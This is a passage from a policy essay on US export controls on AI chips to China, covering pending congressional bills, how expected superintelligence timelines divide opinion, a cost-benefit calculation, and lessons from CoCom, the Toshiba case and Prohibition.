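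As of early December the bill is not law. The defence bill that the House first passed had nothing comparable, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congressional leaders have since agreed to add the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to the final version, but the White House can still lobby for changes. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military funding. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. If they fail, the Democrats who take over Congress in January are likely to try again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,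 Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter controls since Huang's scandal.

This option's main weakness is that a law still needs an administration willing to carry it out. BIS might have too few experts, or the president might tell it to sign the certificates without asking many questions. Tightening the controls would also provoke Beijing further. In July, it was already denouncing the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

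### Why expected timing divides the camps

People who agree about smuggling and China can still disagree about the controls because they expect superintelligence at different times. If it is a few years away, delaying China by a few months could matter enormously. If it is decades away or never comes, China will have time to build its own chips before the delay makes much difference, and it may matter more whose chips and software the rest of the world uses.

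Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, set out these assumptions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The possible answers produce eight "worlds". They discuss export controls only in the four where China is racing:

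| | Copying is hard | Copying is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable | Tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy some time |
| AI levels off | Valuable for slowing China, but they shouldn't hinder American sales elsewhere | Less benefit, and in extreme cases harmful |

Brookings replied in February that AI had "hit a wall" and that the leading models had become hard to tell apart. It concluded that strict controls would mostly cut American companies off from the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace American ones. It also pointed out that the Chinese company Zhipu had trained a capable model, GLM-5, entirely on Chinese chips.

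The reply simplifies the argument it answers by treating difficulty of copying as part of superintelligence, so that the call for the strictest controls follows from superintelligence and a Chinese race alone. Sullivan and Feldman treat copying as a separate question, and they are much less enthusiastic about controls if copying is easy. It seems fairly easy at the moment, since Chinese developers have stayed within about seven months of the leaders, partly through distillation. China also isn't visibly racing, so even someone who expects superintelligence soon might doubt that current conditions call for the strictest controls.

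The claim that AI has hit a wall also looks weaker than it did in February. Amodei thinks progress has sped up since then. Epoch AI's tests showed no acceleration, but steady progress is not a plateau. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies expect progress to continue at a predictable rate as they use more computing power. On that view, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. These leaders have products to sell and may be mistaken, but a government can't safely assume that they're wrong.

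A small chance of early superintelligence can be enough to justify a control. Take the control that costs $12 billion a year and keeps out 800,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose each one kept out is worth $100,000 if superintelligence is near but only $2,000 if it is far off. The control then gains $68 billion in the first case and loses $10.4 billion in the second, so it is worth having if the chance of early superintelligence is above

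10.4 ÷ (68 + 10.4) ≈ 13%

But provocation is also more dangerous if superintelligence is near, because a frightened rival might sabotage data centres or start a war. If that raised the cost of provocation from $6 billion to $40 billion, the gain from the control would fall to $34 billion, and the chance of superintelligence being near needed to justify the control would rise to about 23%. Anyone who thinks provocation would cost more than about $74 billion in that case should oppose this control, however likely they think it is that superintelligence is near.

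Long timelines don't clearly favour selling Nvidia's chips to China either. If China has decades to develop its own chips and is determined to do so, Nvidia will probably lose much of the Chinese market eventually, even if Washington lifts every control. Until then, sales would earn money and might slow Huawei a little, but that is a smaller benefit than lasting Chinese dependence on American technology.

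Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the most likely world, guard against the worst ones and favour policies they can reverse. Keeping the controls is easier to reverse than repealing them, because Washington can lift a ban in a day if superintelligence turns out to be far away but can't recall a million exported chips if it turns out to be close. However, four years of controls have already caused a good deal of resentment, which is also slow to reverse.

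### CoCom and the Toshiba case

An earlier US technology embargo was also widely evaded. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a Paris-based body with no treaty and no enforcement staff. Members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and each government enforced them at home.

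In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The export papers described the machines as simpler models that CoCom allowed. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japan's trade ministry at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. The scandal became public only in 1987, when members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

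The allies responded by reforming the export controls. Japan lengthened prison sentences for illegal exports and hired more officials to check licences. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred the US government from buying from their parent companies. CoCom's members agreed to enforce their rules more strictly and to shorten the list of controlled goods, which they cut much further in 1990. They disbanded CoCom in 1994 because the Soviet Union had collapsed, not because companies had broken the rules.

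It is less clear how much harm the breach did. Soviet submarines did become quieter, but quieter ones had begun to enter service in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Spying by John Walker, an American naval officer, had also shown the Soviets how easily the US Navy could track their submarines.

Historians disagree about CoCom's wider effects too. In *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded that the embargo did little to slow the Soviet economy. In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno judged it more favourably when it concentrated on technology with clear military uses and when the United States obeyed the rules it asked others to follow. In the 1970s the United States requested more exceptions than any other member, which weakened its case for strict controls. The hundreds of thousands of H200s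 that BIS licensed could likewise weaken the US case with the Dutch and the Japanese.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because central planning might have left Soviet computers years behind even without an embargo. Evidence of theft is also ambiguous. In the early 1980s a KGB officer gave France thousands of documents about a large Soviet programme to steal and secretly buy Western technology. They showed that much embargoed technology was getting through, but also that the Soviets badly wanted it.

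CoCom is a better precedent for repairing a leaky control than for predicting whether the chip controls will work. The Soviet Union was a small customer for Western computer companies, so lost sales mattered less than they do with China, and it had nothing like China's control over rare earth supplies. CoCom's members also set the rules together, whereas the United States wrote the chip controls itself and applies them to factories in other countries. But only a few companies make today's best chips and the machines that produce them, so chips should be easier to control than the machine tools, computers and electronics on CoCom's long lists.

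### Keeping a rule that many people break

A widely broken rule does harm regardless of what it restricts. Honest companies lose business to dishonest ones, and people who get used to ignoring one export rule may take the others less seriously. Smugglers who have built routes for chips can use them for other goods. Officials can't pursue every offender, so they choose whom to pursue, and companies with friends in government may hope to be spared. *The Business Times* notes that smuggling cases prove people evade the present rules without proving that stricter ones would work, which is a problem for supporters of stricter controls.

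Prohibition is the usual warning against keeping a ban that cannot be enforced. Americans widely broke the ban on alcohol, gangsters profited from it, and the country repealed it in 1933 because the harm had become intolerable. The ban still reduced drinking, however. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at first and then recovered to 60–70%. Chip smuggling has not produced nearly as much crime, and far fewer people have a reason to take part in it.

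Smugglers would also learn from repeal that Washington gives up if enough people break its rules, which would encourage them to test the equipment controls next. The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted their own companies partly because Washington told them that Chinese AI was a security threat. If Washington then let China buy the best American chips, both governments would have a good reason to let ASML and Tokyo Electron sell China more machines. This is a particular problem for anyone who favours repeal on the grounds that the equipment controls would remain.

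Repealing the controls just after the Super Micro case and Huang's testimony would look like surrender to smugglers. Washington could soften that signal by making repeal part of an agreement with Beijing and explaining it as a trade. It could also shorten the control list, as CoCom did, so that BIS has fewer chips to track. For example, it could free older chips and concentrate its investigators on Blackwells and their successors.
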